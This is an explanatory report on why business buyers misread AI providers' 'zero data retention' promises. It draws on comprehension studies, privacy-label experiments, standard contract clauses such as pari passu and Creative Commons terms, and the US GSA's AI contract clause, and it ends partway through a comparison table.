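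The researchers admit that they probably had some false consensus bias themselves, since several cases they had considered clear turned out not to be. The size of the bias varied a good deal from case to case, and where nearly everyone agreed, participants sometimes slightly underestimated the agreement. The 15-point average therefore can't be used to predict how far a procurement team would misjudge agreement on what "zero data retention" means.

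### Legalese and hidden clauses

Contracts are also harder to read than their subject requires. Eric Martinez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson reached this conclusion in a 2022 paper, *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language*. In experiments they reported the following year, lawyers also understood and remembered legalese less well than a plain version of the same content. The lawyers rated the plain contracts as equally enforceable, so a buyer who asks for a simpler retention clause probably isn't giving up legal protection.

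Plain writing helps with a long sentence that has three conditions in the middle, but it helps less with the phrases that providers advertise, which are already plain. For example, readers can disagree about every important word in "We do not train on your data", even though it contains no legalese.

A buyer who has seen only the short phrase has to guess the exceptions. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested a similar kind of guessing in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took three real contracts from court files, covering a rapper's concert booking, a law firm's fee and a tea company's supply of plastic bottles. They hid one clause in each contract and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four possible outcomes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

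The 465 lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, did so 59% of the time. Six language models averaged 88%. The overall gap between lawyers and lay readers is small enough to be chance, but the gap varied widely between contracts. Lawyers did much better than lay readers on the contracts about the concert and the legal fee, but worse on the one about the bottles.

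In the bottle dispute, the tea company forecast that it would need an extra truckload of bottles, then refused to take it. The hidden clause made the company pay for bottles produced because of a forecast. One of the wrong options was that only a signed purchase order creates a duty to pay, which would be a sensible rule.

Arbel and Hoffman found that the language models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. The models still scored 68% on the original three disputes when given only the contract's title. Their accuracy held up on the bottles and the legal fee, where the deals presumably matched industry norms, but fell almost to chance on the concert, where the deal apparently didn't. All six models also failed a follow-up question about the price of the bottles, getting it wrong in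 all 84 runs that had answered the main question correctly.

Guessing should therefore work fairly well for ordinary exceptions to ZDR. Most lawyers would expect a provider to keep data when a court orders it to, but few would guess that Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, or that Google Cloud keeps prompts for 30 days when a model uses Google Maps. A buyer who asks an AI assistant what a particular provider's ZDR covers runs a similar risk, because an assistant without the full terms may well describe what is normal in the industry instead.

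The comparison is unfair to professionals in one respect, because Arbel and Hoffman prevented their readers from seeing the clause, whereas most of the exceptions to ZDR are on public web pages. A lawyer who finds and opens the right page can read the exceptions instead of guessing, and should do better than 59%. The result is more relevant to a buyer who stops at the sales page.

### Whether expertise prevents misreading

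Experts do know some things that other readers don't, such as how to interpret a policy that doesn't mention a practice. Tang and colleagues describe earlier work by Reidenberg and others in which non-experts often thought such a policy was unclear about the practice. Experts more often concluded, correctly, that the policy allowed it. An expert would therefore notice that Anthropic's training clause doesn't mention evaluation, and ask for wording that covers it.

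General technical knowledge seems to help much less. In the survey of privacy terms, people with a technical background defined 42% of the terms correctly, compared with 38% for everyone else. They answered "I don't know" to only 4% of the questions, compared with 15% for the others, so they gave wrong answers to about 54% of the questions and the others to about 47%. The researchers point out that some of these people may have had partial knowledge that a multiple-choice test couldn't detect. Even so, a procurement team might learn more from a colleague who admits not knowing what "application state" means than from an engineer who guesses confidently.

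Wu and colleagues found no significant effect of technical expertise on how well people understood private browsing, but only about 53 of their participants had relevant degrees or jobs, too few to rule out a modest benefit. They also report that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once recommended the incognito mode in Google's own browser to people who didn't want federal or state authorities to track them, although it doesn't prevent that.

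The judges' results are more encouraging about legal training. On each story, most judges agreed on one answer, while lay readers had split evenly. That agreement helps predict what a court would do with a clause, but a buyer can't use it to find out whether the provider's computers store an uploaded file, because that is an engineering question.

Understanding a ZDR agreement well takes knowledge of both the contract and the organisation's software. Different people may have these two kinds of knowledge, as in the property company's case. None of the experiments tested individuals or teams with both. Such teams could plausibly do much better than any individual in these studies.

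### Whether professionals can simply ask

The obvious objection to this evidence is that professional buyers don't behave like participants in an experiment. The people in Waldon and colleagues' replication spent about three minutes on the task, with nothing at stake and nobody to ask. A bank buying access to a model has weeks, several readers and a contact at the provider. It can also negotiate. More than 100 organisations understood Anthropic's retention rule well enough to object to it, and they worked with the company on storing monitoring data under their own control.

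This is a good reason to expect lower error rates in large, negotiated purchases, but a weaker reason to expect low ones, because people ask about the wording that bothers them. Solan and colleagues point out that the parties to a contract may understand it differently and notice only when a dispute begins. In a 1993 experiment they describe, participants showed false consensus bias even after being warned about it, so a training session for procurement staff is unlikely to be enough.

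Buyers who do notice a gap sometimes leave it alone. Arbel and Hoffman collect several reasons from the literature on contracts. Settling a point can take more effort than it seems to be worth, and raising an unlikely problem can make a company look litigious before the relationship has begun. Sometimes both sides know that they disagree and choose vague wording so that they can sign. An AI vendor with 12 employees and an important customer waiting may well decide not to negotiate with OpenAI over its wording about caches.

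Solan and colleagues also observe that insurers have seen many disputes over the word "pollution" and can draft with those in mind, while a policyholder meets the problem once. A large AI provider similarly hears from thousands of customers and can learn which exceptions surprise them. Solan and colleagues recommend that insurers who use a word unusually broadly make this obvious, perhaps with examples. An AI provider could likewise state next to "zero data retention" that an uploaded file stays until the customer deletes it.

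Asking in writing can have some legal value even if the answer is unhelpful. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, if two parties understand a term differently and only one of them knows it, the other party's meaning prevails. If a hospital emails a provider before signing to say that it understands ZDR to include uploaded files, the email is at least evidence of that understanding. But a judge who finds the contract's wording clear may refuse to consider the email, and the judges in the experiment were quick to assume that others shared their reading. It is safer to state in the contract itself that ZDR includes uploaded files.

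Solan and colleagues suggest that judges who sit together should treat disagreement among themselves as a sign that the wording is ambiguous, even if each of them is confident. A procurement team could easily do the same. Before discussing the contract, the lawyer, the security reviewer and the developer could each write down whether the provider will still have an uploaded lease a month later. If their answers differ, the team knows to ask the provider. If they agree, the team should still check the terms, because all three could have made the same mistake.

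This only works when there is a team. An employee who buys a chatbot on a payment card reads the promise alone, in a few minutes, and is unlikely to contact the provider. The experiments' findings probably apply quite well to that buyer.

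## Privacy labels modelled on food labels: what the tests found

An employee who buys a chatbot alone, on a payment card, is in much the same position as a supermarket shopper, but without a standard label that lists salt in the same place on every brand. Since the 2000s, researchers and regulators have tested similar labels for privacy terms on a few thousand people, nearly all of them consumers. No published test appears to have given such a label to business buyers, or used one to describe what data an AI provider keeps.

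### How a privacy label works

The best-known design comes from Patrick Gage Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Nutrition Label Approach to Privacy Policies* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2016) describes the standard version as a table with ten rows and six columns. Each row is a type of data, such as health information or location, and each column is something a company might do with it, such as marketing. Each cell holds one of four symbols, which show whether the company uses the data in this way, doesn't, does unless the customer opts out, or doesn't unless the customer opts in. Every label comes with the same glossary.

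A company using a standard label can't leave out an embarrassing row or call marketing "improving your experience". Someone who has read one label knows where to look on the next.

The four symbols would work well for promises about training on user data. OpenAI's business terms would get the "only if you opt in" symbol, and a free ChatGPT account would get "unless you opt out". Retention periods fit less easily because they are lengths of time and can differ between a plain question and an uploaded file.

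### The Carnegie Mellon tests

Kelley and colleagues first tried the label on 24 people in a laboratory in 2009. In a larger online experiment, which they summarize in Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2021), they randomly assigned 764 people to one of five formats: the full table, a shorter table, a short standardized text, an ordinary full-length policy, or a layered notice, which is a summary that links to the full policy. Participants answered 15 questions. Some only required them to find the right row or column, while others required them to combine a row with a column or compare two companies.

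Readers gave significantly more right answers with all three standardized formats than with the full policy, which one participant described as "torture to read and understand". They were also 26 to 32% faster with the standardized formats than with the full policy, and 22% faster than with the layered notice.

The standardized text had no grid, so the researchers credited the success to standardization as a whole, including the fixed wording. That should encourage contract lawyers, who can't easily put a coloured grid in an agreement. However, Berkeley Technology Law Journal reports that the short table, which had fewer rows, conveyed less information accurately than the full one.

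The label helped less with harder questions. People still found it difficult to combine a row with a column, or to compare two companies, a routine task for procurement teams. A question about zero data retention (ZDR) can be even harder because the answer may depend on the type of data, the feature, the company and the number of days.

People in every group said they were confident they had understood the single policy they read, including those who read the full policy and gave fewer right answers. Asking buyers whether a label is clear is therefore a poor way to test it.

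*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, an earlier experiment with 749 internet users, compared ordinary policies with layered notices and a standardized bulleted report. It found that no format let people understand companies' practices reliably, and that readers of layered notices were faster but less accurate. This last result should concern AI providers most, because they mostly use a layered format, with "zero data retention" on the sales page and a link to the developer documentation.

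### The American bank form

US regulators have gone furthest in turning a tested table into an official form. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks to tell customers how they share personal information. According to *Financial Privacy*, an archived government page, the agencies that enforce the law chose Kleimann Communication Group in September 2004 to research a better notice. Patrick's *Model privacy notice for US financial industry based on user research* describes 16 months of small studies: two focus groups of ten people, preference tests with seven, a pre-test with four and usability sessions with 35 people in five cities. The designers revised the form at each step.

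The central table lists the reasons a bank might share data. Beside each reason, the bank states whether it shares data for that reason and whether the customer can limit that sharing.

*Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices* (Levy and Hastak, 2008) reports the large test that followed. Interviewers in five shopping areas showed 1,032 people notices from three invented banks, two at a time. Mars shared the least data and offered no opt-outs. Neptune offered the most opt-outs but shared the most data, even after a customer had used every opt-out. Each person saw notices in one of four styles and kept them in hand while answering questions.

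| Style of notice | Gave a correct reason for choosing the bank that shares less | Which bank shares more? | Which bank offers an opt-out? | Which bank shares more after opting out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 40.6% | 1.0 | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| Same content as a bulleted list | 21.1% | 0.6 | 0.0 | -0.6 |
| Typical bank notice of the time | 12.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 | -1.0 |
| Sample clauses published by regulators | 25.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 | -0.5 |

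The first column of results covers the first pair of banks each person saw. The other three columns give average scores over both pairs, from -2 (every answer wrong) to 2 (every answer right).

The table did much better than the typical notice, and about twice as well as a list with the same content. This is slightly at odds with Kelley and colleagues' success with standardized text. People in the bank study had to compare two companies from the start, and a grid may help most with comparisons.

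The last column is the most relevant to ZDR. People had to work out what a bank shares, subtract what the customer can stop, and compare what was left. With every style, they gave more wrong answers than right ones. A buyer who wants to know what ZDR achieves has to do the same subtraction with the provider's default retention, so a retention label should state what the provider still keeps after the buyer turns ZDR on.

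The new table also did worse than the older notices on the simple question of whether Mars offered an opt-out. Many readers of the table thought it did, but Mars shared so little that it had no opt-out. Levy and Hastak suspect that people took "limit or opt out" to mean choosing a bank that shares less. The body of the new notice never used the term "opt-out", so it didn't correct them.

Other people seem to have assumed that a bank with more opt-outs shared less. Of those who chose the bank that shared more and gave its opt-outs as the reason, 17% liked the idea of banks sharing their data with outside companies, compared with 32% of those who gave another reason or none. The first group had probably picked a bank that shared data in ways they didn't want.

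Buyers could easily make the same mistake with AI services. LiveKit gives customers nothing to configure, while OpenAI offers several settings. A buyer who counts controls would rank OpenAI higher without learning what either company keeps. Controls may also make people less careful. In three experiments that the Future of Privacy Forum's collection also summarises, Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein varied how much control students had over publishing their answers. Students with more control were more willing to reveal sensitive information, even though other people had the same access to it.

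After the bank test, the agencies cut the form to two sides of one sheet. Kleimann Communication Group's *Financial Privacy Notice*, a report on testing the revised version, explains that they also moved all critical information to the first page, including a mail-in opt-out form. The agencies adopted the form in 2009. Banks may use another format, but they have a good reason to use this one, because regulators treat a bank that uses it correctly as having met the disclosure rules. A later American effort to standardize short privacy notices for smartphone apps left its user study until near the end, and the study exposed problems that earlier testing could have caught.

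### What banks wrote in the boxes

The testing showed how people read a correctly completed form, but some institutions complete it incorrectly. In 2016, Cranor and colleagues published *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices*, which used software to read notices from 6,191 institutions. Some institutions contradicted themselves, and others told customers they couldn't limit sharing that the law lets customers limit.

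Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, found lower rates of such errors about ten years later, but they also found contradictions between banks' policies, which completing the form correctly doesn't solve. Between October 2024 and January 2025, they collected every privacy policy they could find from more than 2,000 of the largest American banks. About 45% of the banks had more than one policy. Of those, 55%, or roughly 500 banks, denied on the standard form that they shared data with third parties for marketing but disclosed such sharing in another policy.

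Many of these banks may have filled in the form correctly. The form covers information connected with financial products, such as a customer's income, whereas a general website policy also covers browsing data that advertisers collect through cookies. When the agencies designed the form, a bank's paper notice described most of what a customer needed to know. The form's scope stayed the same when banks moved onto websites and phones.

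An AI vendor could produce the same result with a ZDR label that covers its model suppliers but not its own database. The label would also go out of date quickly, since a vendor can add a new feature in a week.

Standard forms did make privacy practices easier to check. Because the boxes are always in the same place, Cranor's team could use software to check thousands of banks and find the ones that contradicted themselves. Checking AI providers the same way would be much harder while a single provider's practices are spread over half a dozen documents.

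### Reading a label and acting on it

Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton are the main sceptics about simplified notices. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), they asked Americans for intimate details about their sexual behaviour and varied the accompanying privacy notice. Some notices followed the usual advice on clear design, and others used a short warning box. These changes had little or no effect on what people understood, how much they revealed or what rights they thought they had.

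Ben-Shahar and Chilton disagree with Kelley and colleagues partly because the two teams measured different things. Kelley's participants had to find facts in a policy and were scored on how many they found. Ben-Shahar and Chilton also tested whether people behaved differently. Someone can understand that a website keeps their answers and still carry on because the survey pays or because they don't mind.

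That can't be the whole explanation, because Ben-Shahar and Chilton found little improvement in understanding either. Differences in attention probably explain much of the rest. Kelley's participants were paid to search the label for answers, while people who want to finish a survey have little reason to study its privacy notice. A security reviewer filling in a questionnaire is more like Kelley's participants, while the employee with the payment card is more like someone taking the survey. A label might therefore help most in organisations that already read the terms.

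People do respond to labels in some purchases. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues report an experiment with 180 participants, for whom the prices they named had real consequences. The labels described five features of internet-connected devices, such as how users log in. Participants were willing to pay significantly more for devices with better practices, and the largest premium was for storing de-identified rather than identifiable data in the cloud.

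In this test, people saw the label while choosing between products, as a procurement team would. But it is troubling that they valued de-identification most, because Tang and colleagues found that many people don't realise de-identified data can sometimes be traced to a person. Buyers may have paid some of the extra money for protection they had overestimated. The word "zero" on an AI label could lead buyers to make a similar mistake, and the vendor would see only that the label increased sales.

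### Apple's app labels

Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020. Developers fill in the labels for their own apps. The labels group data by whether the developer uses it to track people, links it to their identity, or collects it without linking it.

Shikun Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022). The users struggled with the labels' structure and unfamiliar terms, and had trouble relating the labels to the privacy settings on their phones. Some of the difficulty comes from the layout. In an experiment with 200 people, participants answered key questions faster and more accurately with an expandable, colour-coded grid than with Apple's label.

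A better layout doesn't help if the developer fills in the label wrongly. Tianshi Li and colleagues watched 12 developers complete labels for apps they had worked on (*Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, 2022). The developers declared data they didn't collect and omitted data they did. Some misunderstood Apple's definitions, and some didn't know what the outside code in their apps sent to other companies. The AI vendors who couldn't find out what data their provider had trained on were in a similar position.

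Under Apple's rules, a developer "collects" data only if it leaves the device and the developer or a partner can access it for longer than it takes to answer the request. A developer could therefore send a user's medical question to an AI provider and leave it off the label, as long as nobody kept the question afterwards. That is a sensible definition of retention, but most people would probably take "data not collected" to mean that nothing left their phone.

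Labels that software reads can fail too. Older versions of Internet Explorer read a coded privacy policy from each website and rejected certain cookies from sites without a satisfactory one. The browser didn't check whether the codes made sense, so it accepted a sentence from Facebook saying that Facebook had no such policy.

### Labels for AI products

Some companies and regulators have begun to make labels for AI. Twilio, which sells communications software to businesses, introduced "AI Nutrition Facts" in 2023. Its label lists the underlying model and has rows for whether that model was trained on customer data, whether the model's vendor receives customer data, and how long data is kept. These are the right subjects for a buyer, but a "no" in the row about training the underlying model wouldn't rule out training a smaller model on the same data, as Slack did for its emoji suggestions.

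From January 2025, US rules required makers of certified medical-records software to give hospitals a list of facts about the predictive AI tools they supplied, including how developers had trained and tested them. At the end of 2025, the government proposed dropping that requirement. A hospital could use the list to question a supplier about accuracy, but the list wasn't designed to show who keeps the hospital's prompts. The GovAI FactSheet also resembles a label, but its open questions let vendors give very short answers.

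No published study seems to have tested what buyers understand from any of these labels. Twilio's would be a good one to test first, because it is short and already in use, and a researcher could compare buyers' answers with the company's contract.

### Grades and machine-written summaries

A reader with even less time could use a grade. Volunteers at Terms of Service; Didn't Read (ToS;DR) reduce websites' policies to short standard statements and grade each site from A to E. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused*, Soneji, Panda and colleagues (2025) asked 499 Americans to rate 243 of these statements. Each person rated five, so each statement received only about ten ratings.

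On average, people rated their own understanding at 7.4 out of 10. The researchers didn't check whether they were right, and Kelley's confident readers of full policies are a reason to be careful with such ratings. More usefully, people also rated each statement from -10 (strongly favours the company) to 10 (strongly favours the user). They disagreed sharply about "Logs are kept for an undefined period of time." The average was only -2.8, and some people must have thought the statement favoured the user, even though it sets no limit on how long a company may keep its records.

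They agreed much more about "Some personal data may be kept for business interests or legal obligations", which averaged -9.2. Yet the law requires almost every company to keep some records. An AI provider that listed its legal exception in these words could alarm buyers more than one that set no limit on its logs.

Compliance statements did badly in another way. People gave "The service claims to be GDPR compliant for European users" 2.7 out of 10 for understanding, one of the lowest scores. The words are familiar, but readers can't learn from the claim what the company does with any particular file.

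Grades also combine things that buyers need to judge separately. A law firm couldn't tell whether a provider with a B had lost marks for keeping uploaded files or for a rule about refunds.

Instead of a standard label, a language model can write a summary that answers one reader's question. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) describes PRISMe, a browser extension that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate a website's privacy policy. It shows a coloured smiley, a panel of scores and a chat window for questions. The researchers watched 22 people in two German cities use it, including a data protection officer. All of them felt the simpler language helped them understand, but the study didn't test whether they had understood correctly. Two suggested using the tool to assess business partners.

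The researchers found problems in 60 of the 368 chat answers:

| Problem | Answers |
|---|---|
| Incomplete because the tool had fetched only part of the policy | 13 |
| Repeated the policy's reassuring, marketing-like tone | 12 |
| Left out or ignored relevant information | 12 |
| Too general | 8 |
| Invented something | 5 |
| Missed a link or couldn't give step-by-step instructions, because the tool read only plain text | 4 |
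| Misunderstood the question | 4 |
| Seemed to contradict itself | 2 |

Invented answers were rare, though one recommended a service with worse privacy. Omissions would matter more for ZDR. A summary that leaves out Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged content can mislead a security firm even if every sentence is correct. Today's models are far better than GPT-4o and would probably avoid many of these errors, but they still need the right documents. When PRISMe had only part of a policy, it gave vague answers without warning the user. An assistant given a provider's help page but not the customer's amendment could do the same.

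PRISMe also selected different criteria for each website, which several participants found made policies hard to compare. A procurement team could avoid this by having an assistant answer the same questions about every vendor and quote the clause behind each answer. The answers would fill in a label for each vendor, and staff could check the quotations in a few minutes.

### Which features could carry a retention promise

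An AI vendor's label might have a single row for retention, marked "zero". The property company whose agent left a lease and a saved conversation stored with OpenAI could have received that label, because zero data retention (ZDR) was on throughout. The row would only have repeated what was on the sales page.

The most useful feature to borrow is the fixed row that a seller can't leave out. Uploaded files and flagged content need separate rows because providers treat them very differently from ordinary prompts. Each row should give the retention period in words, including "until you delete it" where that applies. Kelley's four symbols could still work for the use of data for training, but they can't show the difference between keeping data for ten minutes and keeping it for two years.

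The label should give the retention periods that still apply when zero data retention (ZDR) is on, since people in the bank study couldn't reliably work out what remained. It also has to name the company each period applies to. A vendor's label would need to show its own storage and its model provider's side by side, or it would repeat the banks' problem of a correct "no" in one document and a "yes" in another.

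Privacy labels need fixed definitions, but these are hard to agree on. If each provider decides whether a cache counts as retention, two labels with "zero" in the same row may describe different practices. If an outside body decides, it may choose a technical meaning that ordinary readers don't share, as Apple did with "collect". Testing a definition on buyers before adopting it would take less effort than changing it later. The bank regulators ran their large test before they adopted their form, though the form still left some readers confused about opt-outs.

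Length is a constraint. OpenAI's exceptions alone would fill a long table, and people in the bank study found contact details most reliably in the shortest notice. But Kelley's full table conveyed more than the short one. A sensible compromise might be one page for the features a buyer plans to use, with a link to a table in the same format for the rest. This carries some of the risk of a layered notice, so the first page should list the features it leaves out.

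A general label can't show how one customer's account is set up, and the setup can change after lawyers approve the label. An AI vendor could fill in a copy for each buyer's setup and issue a new one when the setup changes. Small vendors might find this tedious, but their customers are the least likely to discover the change for themselves.

The buyer would then need to make that copy part of the contract, because a label on a website may be no more binding on the vendor than a sales slide.

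## Standard contract clauses and how well their users understand them

A buyer who wants a retention label to bind the vendor needs contract wording that says so, and drafting it for every purchase is slow. Standard clauses are meant to save that work by letting many parties reuse published wording unchanged. Public bodies and private publishers now offer several sets for AI. No published study appears to have tested whether their users understand them, so the best evidence comes from older standard clauses in government bonds and copyright licences.

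### What a shared clause is for

Suppose a hospital buys AI features from 30 vendors, and each has written its own retention clause. The hospital's lawyer has to read all 30 and remember which vendors count a backup as a copy. If they all used the same clause, she would read it once and then check only the blanks in each contract, such as the number of days. The vendors' lawyers would save time too. If a court ruled on the clause in one contract, the ruling would help everyone interpret it in the other 29.

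That last benefit takes years and depends on successive contracts using the same wording. It also helps if people remember the clause's purpose.

### The pari passu clause

For decades, lawyers put a *pari passu* (Latin for "with equal step") clause in government bonds, promising that the bonds would rank equally with the government's other unsecured foreign debts. Equal ranking has an obvious use when a company goes bankrupt, because creditors of the same rank share whatever is left in proportion to what they are owed. The clause's effect in a government bond was much less clear, because no court can wind up a country and share out its assets.

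The clause had two main readings. The first was that the government promised not to give other creditors legal priority over the bondholders. The second was that it also promised not to pay some creditors while leaving others of equal rank unpaid. The difference matters a great deal to a country in default, which usually wants to pay the creditors who accepted a reduction and nothing to those who refused.

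In 2000 a Brussels court accepted the second reading in the investment fund Elliott's case against Peru, and Peru paid Elliott more than $50 million. Many specialists thought the court was wrong. For their 2013 book, *The 3½ Minute Transaction*, the law professors Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott went through more than a thousand government bond contracts and interviewed the lawyers who worked on such deals. The lawyers gave conflicting accounts of where the clause had come from and what it was for, and most had kept copying it after the Brussels ruling.

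Argentina defaulted in 2001, and creditors holding more than 90% of the debt eventually swapped their bonds for new ones worth far less. An Elliott subsidiary and some other funds refused. Argentina paid the new bonds but not the old ones, and passed a law against settling with the holdouts. In December 2011 a federal judge in New York ruled that Argentina had broken the pari passu clause, and an appeals court agreed the following October. Argentina could no longer pay its new bonds unless it also paid the funds in full, which would have cost about $1.3 billion. It refused, and in July 2014 it defaulted again.

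The second sentence of Argentina's clause promised equal ranking for the country's "payment obligations" as well as for the bonds. The appeals court relied on that sentence, which many other countries' clauses didn't have. Clauses that lawyers had treated as interchangeable could therefore have different effects.

Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017) point out in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* how slowly the market reacted. The rulings put a market worth trillions of dollars at risk, but meaningful revisions began to appear only in late 2014. In the meantime, governments issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected wording.

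Some scholars call a standard clause a contractual black hole when it has lost any meaning a reader could recover. Bernstein (2017), in *Black Hole Apparitions*, a reply to their work, lists the causes they give: lawyers repeat the clause by rote, more or less random variations creep in, and no court or industry body confirms what it means. Even a careful lawyer may copy the clause from the last deal, because it caused no trouble there and the other side would ask what was wrong with it if she changed it.

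Lawyers therefore tend to wait for each other before revising a clause. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) found that widespread change depends on industry-wide events signaling that other lawyers are about to revise their clauses too. Large law firms seem to speed up the change. In the bond market, a trade association published a replacement clause in August 2014, and governments began using it that autumn.

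Argentina's conduct was unusually defiant, and in 2016 the same New York judge ruled that a country doesn't break the clause merely by paying some creditors and not others, so courts did eventually recover some of its meaning. We can also learn only so much about lawyers from the contracts they sign. West (2024), a deal lawyer replying to a later study, complains that academics often theorise about practitioners without talking to them. He credits Choi and Gulati with asking merger lawyers about a common clause on damages, and he concedes that "alien vomit" is an apt description of some versions he has seen.

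### Whether "zero data retention" is going the same way

Companies already repeat the phrase "zero data retention" while defining it differently for caches, logs and flagged content, and no court seems to have ruled on what it means. This resembles the early stage of a contractual "black hole", a standard term repeated by rote until it loses its meaning.

The meaning of "zero data retention" is still easy to recover, because the large providers publish what their versions cover and an engineer can look at what the software stores. Nobody could find out what a "pari passu" clause did by inspecting the bond. The risk of losing the meaning is greater with AI vendors further down the supply chain. A vendor might promise "zero data retention" without defining it, having copied the phrase from a competitor's contract that once linked to OpenAI's documentation. A lawyer who inherits that clause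 in 2030 may be unable to tell whether it was meant to cover uploaded files.

Drahozal (2024), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, argues that clauses from an outside publisher are less likely to become "black holes", terms reused so routinely that they lose their meaning. He also argues that the publisher is more likely to revise them after a bad court decision. He examines arbitration clauses, which both arbitration institutions and law firms produce. An institution that publishes a clause has a reason to keep it working, while nobody in particular is responsible for a clause in a law firm's old deal files. This gives buyers a reason to prefer a clause with a named publisher and a version number.

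### "Noncommercial" and the people who use it

Creative Commons is a nonprofit that publishes free copyright licences, some of which let people reuse a photograph or a song only for noncommercial purposes. Lawyers wrote its definition of "noncommercial", the most contested word in the licences, and it keeps the licence versions in order. Unlike most publishers of standard clauses, it also commissioned research on how people understood that word.

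Netpop Research did the fieldwork for Creative Commons' *Defining “Noncommercial”* (2009). According to Creative Commons, the study included surveys of American creators and users of online content, open polls of Creative Commons supporters around the world, interviews and focus groups.

Creative Commons' NonCommercial licence rules out uses "primarily intended for or directed toward commercial advantage or private monetary compensation". According to the organisation's *Defining Noncommercial report published* (2009), 43% of creators and 42% of users said the licence's definition was essentially the same as their own. Adding those who found it different but compatible brings the totals to 87% and 85%. On their own, these figures make the definition look successful.

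The researchers also asked people to rate uses from 1 (definitely noncommercial) to 100 (definitely commercial). Creators gave uses connected with online advertising an average of about 85, and users about 83. The averages fell to about 59 for creators and about 72 for users when a nonprofit organisation put a work on its website and earned just enough from advertisements to pay for hosting.

It is slightly surprising that users were stricter than creators, since users are the ones who need permission. The exception was personal or private use, which users considered less commercial (16) than creators did (24). Vogele (2009), in *Creative Commons*, quotes the overall finding that creators and users were "more alike than different". The main difficulty was judging specific uses, and Slaw's *Creative Commons*, a post on a Canadian legal site, quotes the report's admission that there was "more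 uncertainty than clarity" about whether these were commercial.

Two colleagues buying an AI service could accept the same definition of "retention" and still disagree about whether it covers a cached prompt. Asking people how a definition applies to a particular file is therefore more useful than asking whether it seems right.

Courts have had to settle some of the open cases. Great Minds, a nonprofit that publishes school materials under a noncommercial licence, sued FedEx Office for charging schools to copy its materials. In 2018 an American appeals court sided with FedEx, because the schools' use was noncommercial and they were allowed to hire someone to do the copying. The definition of noncommercial use hadn't addressed work done by another company, which makes the case an awkward precedent for AI contracts, where another company nearly always does the work.

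A standard clause is hardest to fix once it is widely used. When Creative Commons issued a new version of its licences in 2013, it kept its definition of "NonCommercial" almost unchanged. Redefining the word would have given it one meaning for the huge number of works already licensed and another for new ones.

### The US government's AI clause

The most ambitious recent attempt at a standard AI clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for US federal agencies. It published a first draft in March 2026, a second in June and a final version in late September. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause took effect on 19 October and that officials may also add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that applies while formal rulemaking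 follows.

The GSA clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes in or comes out. It generally doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of AI. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those an employee accepts by clicking a button. This protection is valuable because employees may accept such terms without reading them.

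GSA's March and June drafts both barred contractors from training models on government data. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also named fine-tuning and improving models, which avoids some arguments about what counts as training. According to PubK's summary, the June draft also barred commercial use of the data. Contractors should check the September text for the exact ban, because GSA rewrote several of the definitions that the ban depends on.

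The March draft counted logs and metadata among the outputs that belong to the government. Responding to the June draft, the law firm Alston & Bird said GSA should exclude them. The final definition of outputs leaves out "technical system-level generated information", but GSA added a category called government usage context. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities.

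GSA's definition includes records that are harmless individually but revealing together. A count of requests per hour, for example, is ordinary technical data for most agencies, but it could reveal a good deal if the requests from one military office tripled on a particular night. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed a similar idea in July. Most AI contracts classify data by type, while GSA's definition also depends on what someone could learn from the data. As a result, two readers can disagree about whether an inference is "material".

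Under the clause, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything custom-built when the contract closes, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on what private buyers can borrow from the clause, quotes the clause's list of "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". Few commercial promises are as specific as this duty, which also covers backups and derivatives and requires the contractor to document the deletion.

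An official could still misread a duty to delete data at closeout as zero data retention. By itself, that duty doesn't stop a contractor from holding a prompt from the first week of a three-year contract until the third year. The March draft had a related rule, which Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) describes as a bar on keeping data beyond the contract's scope and duration. That rule also ties the limit to the contract rather than to each request.

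Companies that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A provider that reads flagged prompts would presumably argue that doing so is necessary for security, but the agency might disagree.

### How the other sets compare

The Open Contracting Partnership lists model clauses from the European Union, the Australian government, the Society for Computers and Law and the GovAI Coalition, the network of American public bodies that produced the FactSheet. Private publishers such as Common Paper and Bonterms offer standard software contracts with wording for AI. These sets of clauses differ most in how much of the contract they settle in advance.

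| Clause set | Who writes it | What the parties can change | Where the training and retention terms come from | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause (September 2026) | The buyer | Little, though an official can authorise exceptions to deletion | Mostly the clause itself | US federal agencies |
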